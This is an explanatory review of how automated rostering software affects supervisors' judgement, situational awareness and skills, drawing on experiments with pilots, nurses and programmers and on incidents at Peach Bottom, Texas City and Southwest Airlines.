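According to one of the Amazon documents quoted by IT之家, nobody can really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is partly right, because when a manager overrides a recommendation, nobody sees what would have happened if he had followed it. Comparing the overridden decisions with the accepted ones does not solve the problem, because managers tend to intervene when something is unusual.

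Suppose a station has 1,000 night shifts, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are difficult because people are ill or equipment is out for repair. With the software's roster, a staffing problem would occur on 5% of the ordinary nights and 30% of the difficult ones. The supervisor overrides the roster on 80 difficult nights and 20 ordinary ones. The overrides cut the risk on a difficult night from 30% to 20% and make no difference on an ordinary night.

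| Supervisor's decision | Nights | Nights with a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrode the roster | 100 | 17 | 17% |
| Accepted the roster | 900 | 50 | 5.6% |

Problems occurred three times as often on nights when the supervisor overrode the software, but he prevented eight problems and caused none. An analyst who saw only this table might recommend that he no longer be allowed to override it.

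The bias can also run the other way. Perhaps the managers who edit most carefully also train their staff well, in which case their stores would do better even if the edits achieved nothing. A researcher can adjust for differences that appear in the records, such as the number of people off sick, but a supervisor often overrides because of something that isn't recorded.

An experiment can avoid the problem by randomly selecting which recommendations a manager may change. A plant could not ethically do this for waivers or for decisions to stand down operators who seem exhausted. It could do so for reassignments, where the software's roster and the supervisor's alternative are both lawful and fully staffed, but the choice matters least for safety in those cases.

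Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a large field experiment, supports the view that better forecasts do not necessarily lead to better profits. Profit is an even less reliable guide to safety than forecast accuracy is to profit. Overrides that saved overtime on 99 nights but left the safe-shutdown post empty on the hundredth would look good in a productivity report. Supervisors in hazardous plants also have fewer chances than shop managers to learn which of their overrides help. A shop manager can see from the week's sales whether an extra cashier was worth having, but a supervisor who sends a tired operator home rarely finds out whether that prevented a mistake.

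### Why nurses and ward managers change rosters

Interviews can reveal reasons for overrides that the records leave out, though they can't measure whether an override helped. The 24 Australian nurses whom Booker and colleagues interviewed often let staff preferences overrule good practice on fatigue. Some wards let staff choose half their shifts, while others granted nearly every request. One nurse tried to give people two days off after a night shift, unless they preferred something else. Another was trying to reduce the number of late shifts followed by early ones, but when she changed the roster, staff swapped back because they liked to finish a run of work on an early shift and have the rest of the day free.

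A nurse whose late shift ends at 21:30 and whose early shift starts at 07:00 has nine and a half hours to travel home, eat, sleep and return. The planner who approves such a swap has local knowledge of what people want, but not of how tired they will be. Most interviewees assumed that their employer had a fatigue policy but did not know what it contained. One manager received all the incident reports but did not ask whether fatigue had played a part, so she could not have learned that one of her rosters had contributed to an error.

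*The challenge of rescheduling nursing staff* shows how people behave when they distrust the software. Clark, Moule and colleagues (2014) studied four wards at a mental-health trust in south-west England that used a program called RosterPro. They logged staff shortages for a week, then interviewed the three managers responsible. Across 84 shifts, they recorded 59 shortages of qualified nurses and seven of unqualified staff. The managers thought they could have anticipated most of the serious ones. Dealing with a shortage often took four hours of managers' and other staff's time.

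One manager had approved a month's roster that then disappeared from the system, and re-entering it took four hours. Another felt that she was checking the data every day. All the wards kept paper rosters because managers believed that the electronic one was regularly out of date. This distrust is the opposite of automation complacency, but the checking took time that managers could have spent on other duties, and each ward had two rosters that might disagree. In a plant, a swap recorded only on paper could let someone exceed a limit on working hours without a warning from the software.

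In 2024, before building their trial model, Renggli and colleagues held four focus groups with 21 nurses, managers and temporary staff in Switzerland. Thirteen participants thought AI scheduling could improve efficiency and fairness, while eight worried about its reliability and the loss of human oversight. Participants hoped for a neutral first draft that people could adjust, which might make arguments over shifts less emotional. They also feared that staff would rely too heavily on the system and struggle if it failed. The participants were volunteers describing their expectations, and people who intend to check every draft may stop after a year of good ones.

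### How to read an override rate

Software can easily count overrides, but the override rate alone does not show whether people are still using their judgement. Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics* cites research on 99 million shifts in which managers overrode the AI-generated schedule for 84% of them. Indeavor, a workforce software company, attributes this to poor data, which it sells a product to fix. Poor data is a plausible cause, but the overrides could also reflect habit or managers protecting their own departments.

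The rate also depends on what counts as an override. The Turkish hydroelectric station needed seven people on each of three daily shifts, which makes 651 assignments in a 31-day month. A supervisor who swaps one shift between two people every month changes two assignments each time, or 0.3% of them, but overrides 100% of the monthly rosters. Belk's 50% and the 84% that Indeavor cites may therefore measure different things.

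A low rate is just as hard to interpret. It may mean that people have noticed the software works well. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that people adjusted forecasts less as the algorithms improved. But the recorded rate also falls when managers tell people to leave the software alone, as Amazon's did in 2019, or when people make their changes on paper. A supervisor with only two qualified operators may accept a roster he dislikes because he has no alternative. Near the end of a night shift, he may be too tired to check it.

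Fear of blame can also lower the override rate. A supervisor who accepts a bad roster shares responsibility with the planner and the software's supplier, but the log shows his name if he overrides a good one. Amazon began tracking manual changes more closely as part of its move towards enforcement. Such tracking can discourage hoarding, but it may also discourage changes that a manager can't easily justify in writing, such as moving someone who doesn't look well.

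The override rate may also jump after a single mistake. Walton College reports that managers react more strongly to poor performance from AI-based forecasting than from traditional models. John Aloysius, a researcher there, explains that people expect more of AI. A rise in overrides after a conspicuous error may therefore reflect managers' disappointment, even if the software is no worse than before.

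Two supervisors can have the same override rate but very different judgement. Suppose each reviews 100 rosters, five of which contain a serious error, and overrides five. One catches all five errors, while the other changes five sound rosters and approves every faulty one. Counts of nuclear waivers have the same weakness as override rates, since they do not show how many requests a shift manager should have refused. To tell the two supervisors apart, a station would need to know how many faulty rosters each one caught and how many sound ones each left alone. Laboratory researchers can find this out by planting errors. A station could estimate it by asking a second qualified person to review a sample of rosters without knowing what the supervisor had decided.

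## Experiments on awareness, reliance and retained skill

No known experiment has planted errors in rosters to see whether plant supervisors catch them. The closest experiments involve students assembling Lego, ward managers with an AI adviser and airline pilots steering around storms. They measure what people know about a plan they did not make, and how readily they accept a poor one. Other studies, mostly of pilots and doctors, look for a loss of skill over months or years.

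### Keeping track of a team that a robot schedules

Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017), in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, varied how much of a small team's work a robot assigned. Each of 20 university students worked with a robot and an experimenter who played a human assistant. Each team had to fetch and build eight kits of Lego parts. Some students assigned every task, others chose only their own tasks and the robot divided up the rest, and for a third group the robot assigned everything. All the students had three minutes to study the finished schedule before work began.

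About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenters stopped the team and tested what the student knew about the team's work. They adapted a method Endsley devised for pilots, in which the experimenter blanks the cockpit displays and asks the pilot what they showed. The student, who had no warning of the test, had to say what each team member had done, was doing and would do next. The score is the number of mistakes, so 0 is perfect. If the assistant is fetching kit C and the student says she is building kit A, that counts as two mistakes, one for naming a wrong task and one for leaving out the right one.

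| Average mistakes about | Student assigned all tasks | Student and robot shared the assigning | Robot assigned all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What everyone is doing now | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| Everything the team has done so far | 3.38 | 6.67 | 7.88 |

For current tasks, the only statistically significant gap was between the shared schedule and the robot's. For past tasks, it was between the student's schedule and the robot's, and it was barely significant. Both gaps exceed one standard deviation, which is a large effect. But each group had only about seven people, and significant effects in small experiments tend to be overestimates.

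Gombolay and colleagues also asked the students to say who would take over the remaining tasks if the robot dropped out, which is similar to the question a shift manager faces when a worker calls in sick. The published results do not include the scores for this question.

Students whose robot did all the scheduling were less confident that they knew what their teammates were doing than students who made the schedule themselves. This is mildly reassuring, because a supervisor who knows he has lost track can check the roster. However, students who shared the scheduling were also less confident than those who did it themselves, even though they made the fewest mistakes about current tasks. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to who needed to check the roster.

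The Lego experiment lasted a few minutes, whereas crew planning goes on for months, and the differences between them could make a supervisor's awareness better or worse than the students'. A supervisor can consult the roster whenever he likes, whereas the students had to answer from memory. He has also known most of his crew for years, and using software does not remove that knowledge. However, the students had three minutes to study 14 fetching and building tasks, or about 13 seconds for each. At that rate, a planner would need two hours and 20 minutes to study the 651 monthly assignments at the Turkish hydroelectric station. In Suita, the planner spends about an hour presenting, revising and checking the whole draft.

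The experiment also had no group for whom another person made the schedule. The students may have lost track because a robot made the schedule, or because they didn't make it themselves. If the second explanation is right, a shift manager whose rosters have always come from a planner is already in the position of the third group, and would lose little awareness if software replaced the planner.

### Experiments with people who make schedules

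In *Crew Autonomy Scheduling*, NASA researchers Torr, Lee and Marquez asked 11 people to schedule activities on a tablet, as astronauts far from Earth may one day have to do. The easiest plans, with 12 activities, took a little over two minutes on average, and the hardest, with 36, took 12 minutes. The researchers chose a measure of situational awareness but left its analysis for later. Participants built every plan by hand, so the results could not have shown how automation affects awareness.

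*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a hospital experiment with 16 staff who make rosters for a living, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. They used a program that suggested six changes to a roster for 22 fictitious nurses. A typical suggestion gave somebody a day off instead of an early shift. Each participant worked with one version that gave a short reason for each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and one that didn't. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

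On average, people accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions, whether or not the program gave reasons. But when it gave reasons, the median share of viewing time that participants spent on the roster itself fell from 71% to 64%, and they spent more of it on the advice. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the roster by eye, but early automation complacency would look much the same. The results don't show which explanation is right, because the researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted, not how many they should have accepted. People who were more confident in their decisions accepted fewer, so at least some of them may have been weighing the advice against their own judgement.

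The program also forecast staff absences and how much care patients would need, with a shaded band that was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. Participants scored about 0.95 out of 1 at finding the days that needed action, but below 0.4 at finding the days when the forecast of care was most certain. The bands also reduced their confidence in their decisions, from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. A supervisor in the same position would know which nights the software had flagged but not how certain each warning was.

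After a sick call, a supervisor repairs a schedule that a computer built, a task that none of the work above covered. *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency* describes research on that task in factories, where designers often propose that the machine build the production schedule and people only reschedule. According to the paper, even experts who know a machine's limits may adopt its proposals without question. People rescheduled better and were less complacent when the computer's schedule was laid out as they expected. Trying to understand the algorithm took so much effort that people performed poorly.

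Two rosters can have the same penalty even though one keeps each crew together in a familiar rotation and the other scatters crew members across the month. A roster planner will probably spot a gap more easily in the first, and explaining the penalty weights may help the planner less than a familiar rotation does.

### Drawn to a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested people with a poor plan. They gave 30 airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially, four flights with bad weather ahead. Ten pilots sketched new routes on a map themselves, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer displayed a route as soon as it detected a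 problem.

On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the automatic suggestion ran between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. The computer proposed this route because it treated the forecast as certain. Only one of the ten pilots who had to sketch chose it, compared with three of those who could ask for a suggestion and four of those who got one automatically. With groups this small, a gap at least as wide as the one between one in ten and four in ten would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if the design of the system made no difference.

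The first flight provides firmer evidence that suggestions change what people choose. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with access to suggestions took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to a storm. Only two of the ten sketchers did, and six others stayed further from the storm. All these routes were reasonable, so the difference did no harm on that flight.

Layton and colleagues reject the explanation that the pilots who took the poor route were lazy. On the third flight, nine of the ten who received an automatic suggestion worked out alternatives in a different direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several looked at a western route, saw moderate turbulence near the end of it, and went back to the computer's eastern route by default, without considering whether the storms beside that route might grow.

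The sketchers had to plan one leg at a time. On the first flight, this made them zoom in on the point where they would turn towards their destination, where they could see how close the next leg came to the storm. Several then wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The other pilots mostly looked at a finished route on a national map and thought it seemed fine. This is good experimental support for the idea that people learn something by building a plan.

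Rostering software often shares the flight computer's weakness of treating what people have entered as certain. If an operator is recorded as returning from sick leave on Tuesday, the software will roster him for then, even if everyone who has spoken to him doubts he will be back.

However, sketching also led to some inefficient routes. On the second flight, four of the ten sketchers chose a southern route into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and burned 3% more fuel. Three sketchers never looked at the wind map. On the third flight, one flew right round the storm and used 24% more fuel than a sensible western route needed. Planning by hand made the pilots study the legs they were drawing, but did not ensure that they checked other important information.

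Airline dispatchers are more like roster planners than pilots are, because they plan from the ground rather than while flying. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* draws on both groups and reports that an early suggestion from the computer could change how people assessed the situation and judged the alternatives. A poor suggestion could push them strongly towards a poor decision.

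The same thing could happen after a sick call. A supervisor who consults the software before considering who could cover the safe-shutdown post may never think of Dee, whose new qualification nobody has entered.

### The general case for harm

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation might make the people it depends on less skilled. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people keep the skills to take over only by using them. After years of watching, a once-skilled operator may perform like a beginner, yet he has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and he needs to be more skilled than average.

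Bainbridge also observed that operators who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time. A supervisor who gets a sick call an hour before the shift has some time to assess the situation, unless he is busy with another problem, such as a faulty pump.

She also argues that if designers use a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, the person cannot check its reasoning and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This applies even more directly to rosters. A planner in Suita could not confirm by hand that the software had found the best roster, but could easily see that it had assigned two people who can't work together to the branch office.

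*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) extends the argument to software that writes text and code, whose users have moved from producing work to evaluating it. In the studies it reviews, some programmers, especially less experienced ones, skimmed AI-written code instead of reading it closely. In an older experiment with a spacecraft simulator, operators followed a computer's recommendations without properly checking them and missed failures. A new planner who has never built a roster may be more like the inexperienced programmers than like the Suita planner, who did the job for years.

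Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of Bainbridge's argument in 1995, using an expert system that automated decisions in a navigation task. When the system failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide for themselves. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Automation mainly weakened people's understanding of the relevant facts, which they still noticed. A supervisor could likewise know who is on shift without realising which position is thinly covered.

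Later research tried intermediate arrangements, in which a person and a computer share the decision, as in hybrid rostering. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes one such experiment, by Endsley and David Kaber. As Gombolay and colleagues summarise it, more automation improved performance while it worked but made people perform much worse after it failed. Sharing a task could also reduce awareness. In the Lego experiment, however, students who shared the scheduling knew at least as much about current tasks as those who did all of it. The way people share a task may matter more than whether they share it, because the students made a real choice about their own work, whereas somebody who only approves a computer's choices may learn much less.

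In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, when a system did more of the work, people performed better and had a lighter workload as long as it functioned properly. When it failed, they performed worse, and they had less situational awareness. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses in performance and awareness were most likely when a system went beyond analysing information and began to choose what to do. Rostering software that drafts the roster makes such choices, so it is riskier than software that only adds up hours.

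### A dispute over nuclear simulators

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the lumberjack effect, the expected trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. They tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. If the effect holds anywhere in the nuclear industry, it ought to appear in control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they had already questioned whether existing human performance data were suitable for design decisions about complex work.

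Experts in a control room might cope better than volunteers in a laboratory because they know how the plant should behave, have colleagues and written procedures, and can compare several instruments. If an automatic valve fails to open, for example, the level in a tank will soon be wrong, whatever the automation's display shows. In a simple laboratory task, the automation may be the participant's only source of information.

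Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited what anyone could conclude from the study. As their title indicates, they accepted that the degree of automation (DOA) had no effect in the study but did not consider this a proper test of their model. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning accused the critics of a misrepresentation, responded to each of five criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion.

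Each side has an interest in the outcome, since Onnasch and Wickens worked on the meta-analysis and Jamieson and Skraaning on the simulator study. Researchers can also rarely recruit many licensed crews for a simulator, so a study may miss a real effect, just as ten pilots in a group were too few to show whether suggestions made the poor route more popular. The simulator study is therefore a good reason not to assume that laboratory results apply to experts at work, but a weaker reason to think that automation does them no harm.

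The dispute matters less for rosters than for control rooms, partly because the operators in these studies were experts at the task that the researchers automated. US stations train their operators on simulators throughout their careers. The Australian nurses who built rosters had no comparable training, and a shift manager may likewise be an expert on reactors but a novice at rebuilding a roster. If so, he resembles the laboratory volunteers more than the simulator crews.

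### Automation that changes with the workload

Some designers hope to avoid the trade-off by varying how much the computer does. Adaptive automation does this in real time, for example by taking over more work when an operator is overloaded. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, reviewed the research for the NRC, interviewed specialists and visited a company that was designing such systems for nuclear plants. They found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators understand what it was doing. It also helped people recognise and recover from failures, though the evidence on this was limited.

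O'Hara and Higgins reported that adaptive systems worked better if they followed the same etiquette as a human crew, which presumably includes not interrupting somebody during a delicate task. A rostering program could follow that principle by choosing a lawful replacement itself while the supervisor is dealing with an alarm, and leaving the choice to him on a quiet night. This would give him some practice without adding to his work during an alarm. But the findings concern automation that adjusts within a shift, and they don't show that a planner who handles a few sick calls would remember how to build a month's roster.

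Their review also helps explain why absences may become harder to cover. Labour makes up well over half the cost of operating and maintaining a typical nuclear plant, and designers of small modular reactors hope to save money by automating more and employing fewer people. A supervisor with a crew of six has fewer people to keep track of than one with a crew of twelve, but is less likely to have anyone spare.

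### Skills that fade

A supervisor who has lost track of tonight's crew can catch up by reading the roster and talking to people, but ten minutes of reading will not help one who has forgotten how to rebuild a roster or never learned. Awareness and skill therefore need different tests. Researchers can measure awareness by asking supervisors about the current shift, but to measure skill they have to see how well supervisors can rebuild a roster without the software.

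Some of the best evidence comes from airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Most could still fly well by hand, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that computers usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

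Rostering is entirely mental work, so it may be more like the skills the pilots had trouble with than like handling the controls. But Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they had used automation, or compare them with similar pilots who had flown without it. Some may never have been good at navigating without a map display. The study therefore shows which skills were weak, but only suggests that automation had weakened them.

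A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared doctors' colonoscopy results before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. It covered only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

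Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which makes the fall more surprising. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the researchers did not randomly assign examinations to the earlier or later period, so the patients may have differed or the doctors may have been busier in the later months. Even if the AI caused the whole fall, three months seems a short time to lose such a practised skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the computer to highlight something and searched less carefully when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

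Automation can also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to use an unfamiliar code library and were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without. The group with the assistant did not finish the work significantly faster. Some who asked the AI about concepts, instead of letting it write the code, scored well.

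Random assignment makes this better evidence of causation than the studies of pilots or doctors, but the quiz measured what people had learned within about an hour, so it doesn't show what they would know a year later. The result is most relevant to a planner who takes over after the software arrives. In Suita, such a planner may learn to operate the software without learning why moving one person's day off leaves the main office short-staffed.

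*The Scheduling Conundrum*, an opinion article in the trade magazine *Mass Transit*, warns that decades of progress in automated rostering have left public-transport schedulers with less in-depth knowledge of how schedules work. The claim is plausible and fits the experiments, but nobody appears to have tested transport schedulers without their software.

### What carries over to a roster

Most of these experiments put people under time pressure, but supervisors and planners can usually take their time over a roster. An operator may have minutes to respond to an alarm, whereas a planner publishes a roster weeks ahead and other people read it. Three people who each independently catch half the errors will together catch seven out of eight, but they will catch fewer if each assumes that the others have checked. Even so, a roster gets more chances for correction than a control action does, so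 errors are less likely to be missed here than in a cockpit. But people mostly check their own days, so showing staff a draft protects individuals better than it protects the cover a supervisor depends on when somebody falls ill.

Rostering is usually slow, but when someone calls in sick an hour before a shift, the supervisor may take the first name the software offers, just as some pilots returned to the first route the computer suggested. This is most dangerous when the records are out of date and the supervisor needs to know things about the crew that aren't on the screen.

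Whether a supervisor knows where the crew is thin depends on how he used to find out. The experiments with students and pilots both suggest that people notice more when they make at least some of the decisions themselves. A supervisor who used to build the roster will therefore probably lose some of this knowledge when rostering is automated, although nobody has measured how much he would lose or how much he could recover by talking to his crew. A supervisor who always received the roster from a planner has less to lose directly.

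The meta-analysis also found that automation reduced workload while it was working, which supports the hypothesis that a supervisor who no longer builds rosters has more attention for the plant. The benefit could be large in air traffic control, where watch supervisors draw up each day's roster themselves. However, none of these experiments tested whether people used the freed attention to monitor something more important.

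Planning is probably the most vulnerable skill. By the Suita planner's estimates, the software has taken away at least 84 hours a year of practice at assigning days. That makes no difference in an ordinary month, but it matters if the software breaks down, or if so many people are ill that it can't find a roster and somebody has to decide which requirement to give up.

The loss of skill may also take years to appear. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had previously run it by hand, and that later generations would not have their skills. Similarly, the first planners to use rostering software had previously built rosters by hand. A study that tested them a year after the software was introduced might find that they could still build a good roster on paper, but it would not measure the skills of the planners who later replace them.

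## Incident investigations: when rosters or rostering systems failed

Planners who build rosters by hand can put exhausted people on shift, and supervisors who see the problem can fail to act. At the Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania, control-room staff slept on duty. At BP's Texas City refinery, operators had worked for weeks without a day off before an explosion in 2005. Neither case involved automated rostering. Two airlines, Southwest and IndiGo, later failed to recover when their crew rosters broke down. The main harm was cancelled flights, but these cases are the clearest tests of whether people can take over rostering on a large scale.

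### Peach Bottom, 1987

On 24 March 1987 the NRC heard that operators at Peach Bottom had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the station's only running reactor to shut down. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) describes at least five months in which operators, and sometimes shift supervisors, periodically slept or neglected their duties, particularly between 23:00 and 07:00. On at least two occasions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, and checking the names on the roster would not have revealed this.

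The roster probably made matters worse. The NRC criticised the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for relying on inadequate staffing and excessive overtime, and plant managers for failing to control the overtime. These criticisms appear in an undated chart filed with Gutierrez's *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (1987), a memo on a related matter. The NRC's 1982 guidelines on working hours bound a station only if it had written them into its own specifications or procedures, according to *Case Study*, a chapter on control-room operators in *Biological Rhythms*.

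The NRC concluded that shift supervisors, shift superintendents and the plant managers above them either knew about the sleeping and condoned it or should have known. They had already had a warning in June 1985, when an NRC inspector saw an operator at the reactor controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had only been trying to make the inspector think he was asleep.

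A shift superintendent could have woken the operators, relieved them or reported them. According to the NRC's chart, the superintendents instead took part in improper activities themselves and told neither their managers nor the NRC. Finding replacements would have been harder, because Philadelphia Electric admitted in its *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* that it had failed to start training new operators in time. Training could take up to six years, so nobody could fix a shortage on the night it became obvious. The shortage might explain why superintendents kept tired operators on shift, but not why they let them sleep.

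Sources disagree about how much fatigue contributed to the episode. *Biological Rhythms* attributes it to poor management, fatigue and disrupted body clocks. In *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the Union of Concerned Scientists calls it a deliberate practice that managers knew about and tolerated. The heavy overtime and the concentration of sleeping on night shifts suggest that fatigue mattered, but some operators were also playing video games, which is hard to blame on tiredness. A fatigue model might have identified the worst shifts, but it could not have made a superintendent act on what he saw.

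The shutdown lasted two years and cost the company about $250 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators, its first against individuals. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) says NRC staff set aside the company's first recovery plan partly because it did not address why managers had been unable to find the problem themselves. The later plan included a permanent reserve of licensed operators, a target of 85 licensed staff and more opportunities to work away from shifts.

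The company also replaced its shift superintendents with shift managers who held degrees. When NRC commissioner James Curtiss visited in March 1989, he learned that four of the six managers were due to move to other jobs within six to ten months. A memo filed with Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) says that this worried him, because their successors would need time to fit in with their crews just as the reactors were restarting. The company answered that it already had capable replacements in training, but it did not address how well they would know their crews.

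### Texas City, 2005

The explosion at Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit after maintenance. For three hours they did not notice that liquid was entering the tower but not leaving the unit.

According to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the operator at the control board was on his 29th consecutive 12-hour day. Three colleagues had worked 31, 33 and 37 days in a row. They were all working 84 hours a week, well above the 72 that US nuclear stations now allow. The board operator was sleeping five to six hours a night, about an hour and a half less than on his normal schedule. The CSB calculated that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep over the 29 days.

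No hard limit prevented this roster. BP had no fatigue policy, its contract with the union set a minimum number of weekly hours but no maximum, and the industry standard RP 755 did not yet exist. BP expected operators to work every day of the maintenance period unless they took holiday or had circumstances that managers would consider case by case. Operators could therefore ask for a day off, but supervisors were not required to identify those who needed one.

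The crew also lacked the right people. The board operator was running three process units, which BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal operation. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had called for a second board operator during startups, and a supervisor raised the same concern with managers five months before the explosion. Two technicians who knew the unit were on site that day, but they were working on another unit, where they earned more. Moving one of them back would have been an ordinary reassignment.

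One day supervisor had left for a family medical emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit replaced him. The other day supervisor had little technical knowledge of the unit, and it was unclear who was in charge of it. Shortly after 13:00 the absent supervisor phoned in and suggested opening a valve to relieve the pressure, but nobody on the call discussed whether the tower was too full. Plans for covering absences tend to assume that the supervisor will be there to carry them out.

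The CSB concluded that fatigue had probably contributed to the accident by impairing the operators' judgement and keeping their attention on pressure spikes instead of what was causing them. But the instruments would have misled a rested operator too. About a quarter of an hour before the explosion, the level reading corresponded to 7.9 feet of liquid, while the true level was 158 feet. A backup alarm had failed, and the gauge glass on the tower was too dirty to read. The CSB also blamed poor training, a badly designed display and years of cost-cutting. A better roster might have prevented the accident, most plausibly by providing a second person to question the readings, but the evidence isn't enough to show that it would have.

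Rostering software would have helped only if somebody had given it a limit on consecutive days or a rule requiring two board operators for a startup. Managers had not included the second operator in the startup procedure, so they probably would not have added that rule to the software either. Automation might have helped indirectly by giving the unit's training coordinator more time to train people. He spent only about 5% of his time on training, and his other jobs included scheduling staff and filling in on shift.

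### Southwest Airlines, 2022

Southwest's software for reassigning crews kept running throughout the December 2022 disruption. The airline still cancelled 16,900 flights in 11 days and stranded more than two million passengers, according to ch-aviation's *Southwest hit with $140mn fine after storm cancellations*.

Southwest's chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), explained to the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* how a storm disrupted the airline's crew rosters. Southwest's crews generally work three-day assignments that start and end at one of 11 bases. The storm stopped nearly all its flights at Denver and Chicago Midway, the bases for a quarter of its crews. If a crew cannot leave Denver on Thursday, its Friday and Saturday flights also lack a crew, wherever they depart from.

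Schedulers had to update each crew's assignment before the software could find cover for those flights, and cancellations came in faster than they could make the updates. If they could process 100 changes an hour and 130 arrived, 300 would be waiting after ten hours, and a new change would take three hours to reach the software. By then, the flight's departure time might have passed. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, said the technology was having to solve problems "already in the past".

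Staff then tried to match crews to aircraft with pencil and paper, but they first had to locate the crews. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union, described to the same Senate hearing incorrect crew lists and pilots who spent hours on hold trying to reach a scheduler. ABC 17 News quotes a message to one cockpit: "Sched is asking to confirm who is operating this flight". The schedulers could not use their judgement about who should fly because they did not know where crews were. In Endsley's terms, they had lost the first level of situational awareness.

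Murray's figures suggest that the airline had enough pilots. Between 1,000 and 2,500 of them a day were travelling as passengers to get into position. One pilot spent five days doing only this and ended up 1,000 miles from his base. The union also estimates that over 1,000 pilots were on duty for more than 15 hours, so a rostering failure can cause fatigue as well as cancellations.

Southwest recovered by reducing its schedulers' workload. On 26 December it decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days, and on 30 December it resumed its normal schedule with few problems. In the example above, if new changes fall from 130 to 70 an hour, the schedulers clear the backlog of 300 in ten hours without working any faster. Murray objects that the cut was crude because most of the cancelled flights still had a captain and first officer assigned. He may be right, but schedulers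 who had lost track of their crews would have struggled to identify which of those assignments were still workable.

A nuclear station can also reduce its work, by postponing maintenance or shutting down the reactor, but it still needs a minimum crew afterwards. Its supervisors can find people much more easily. A shift manager can account for a crew of twelve in minutes, whereas Murray's union alone represents more than 10,200 pilots. Finding people would be harder during a refuelling outage, which involves many contractors.

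#### Whose fault it was

The company and the union agreed that the volume of changes had overwhelmed the schedulers and that the software could not deal with the backlog, but they disagreed about why. Watterson stressed the storm's severity and poor communication between control centres. Murray blamed years of underinvestment and pointed to a smaller breakdown in October 2021, when Florida thunderstorms led to over 2,200 cancellations. Southwest used one program to reroute aircraft and another to reassign crews, and the first took little account of whether crews were available. According to Murray, other airlines used the same crew program during the storm without trouble. If so, the fault lay less in the program than in how Southwest used it, although other airlines may have had fewer stranded crews.

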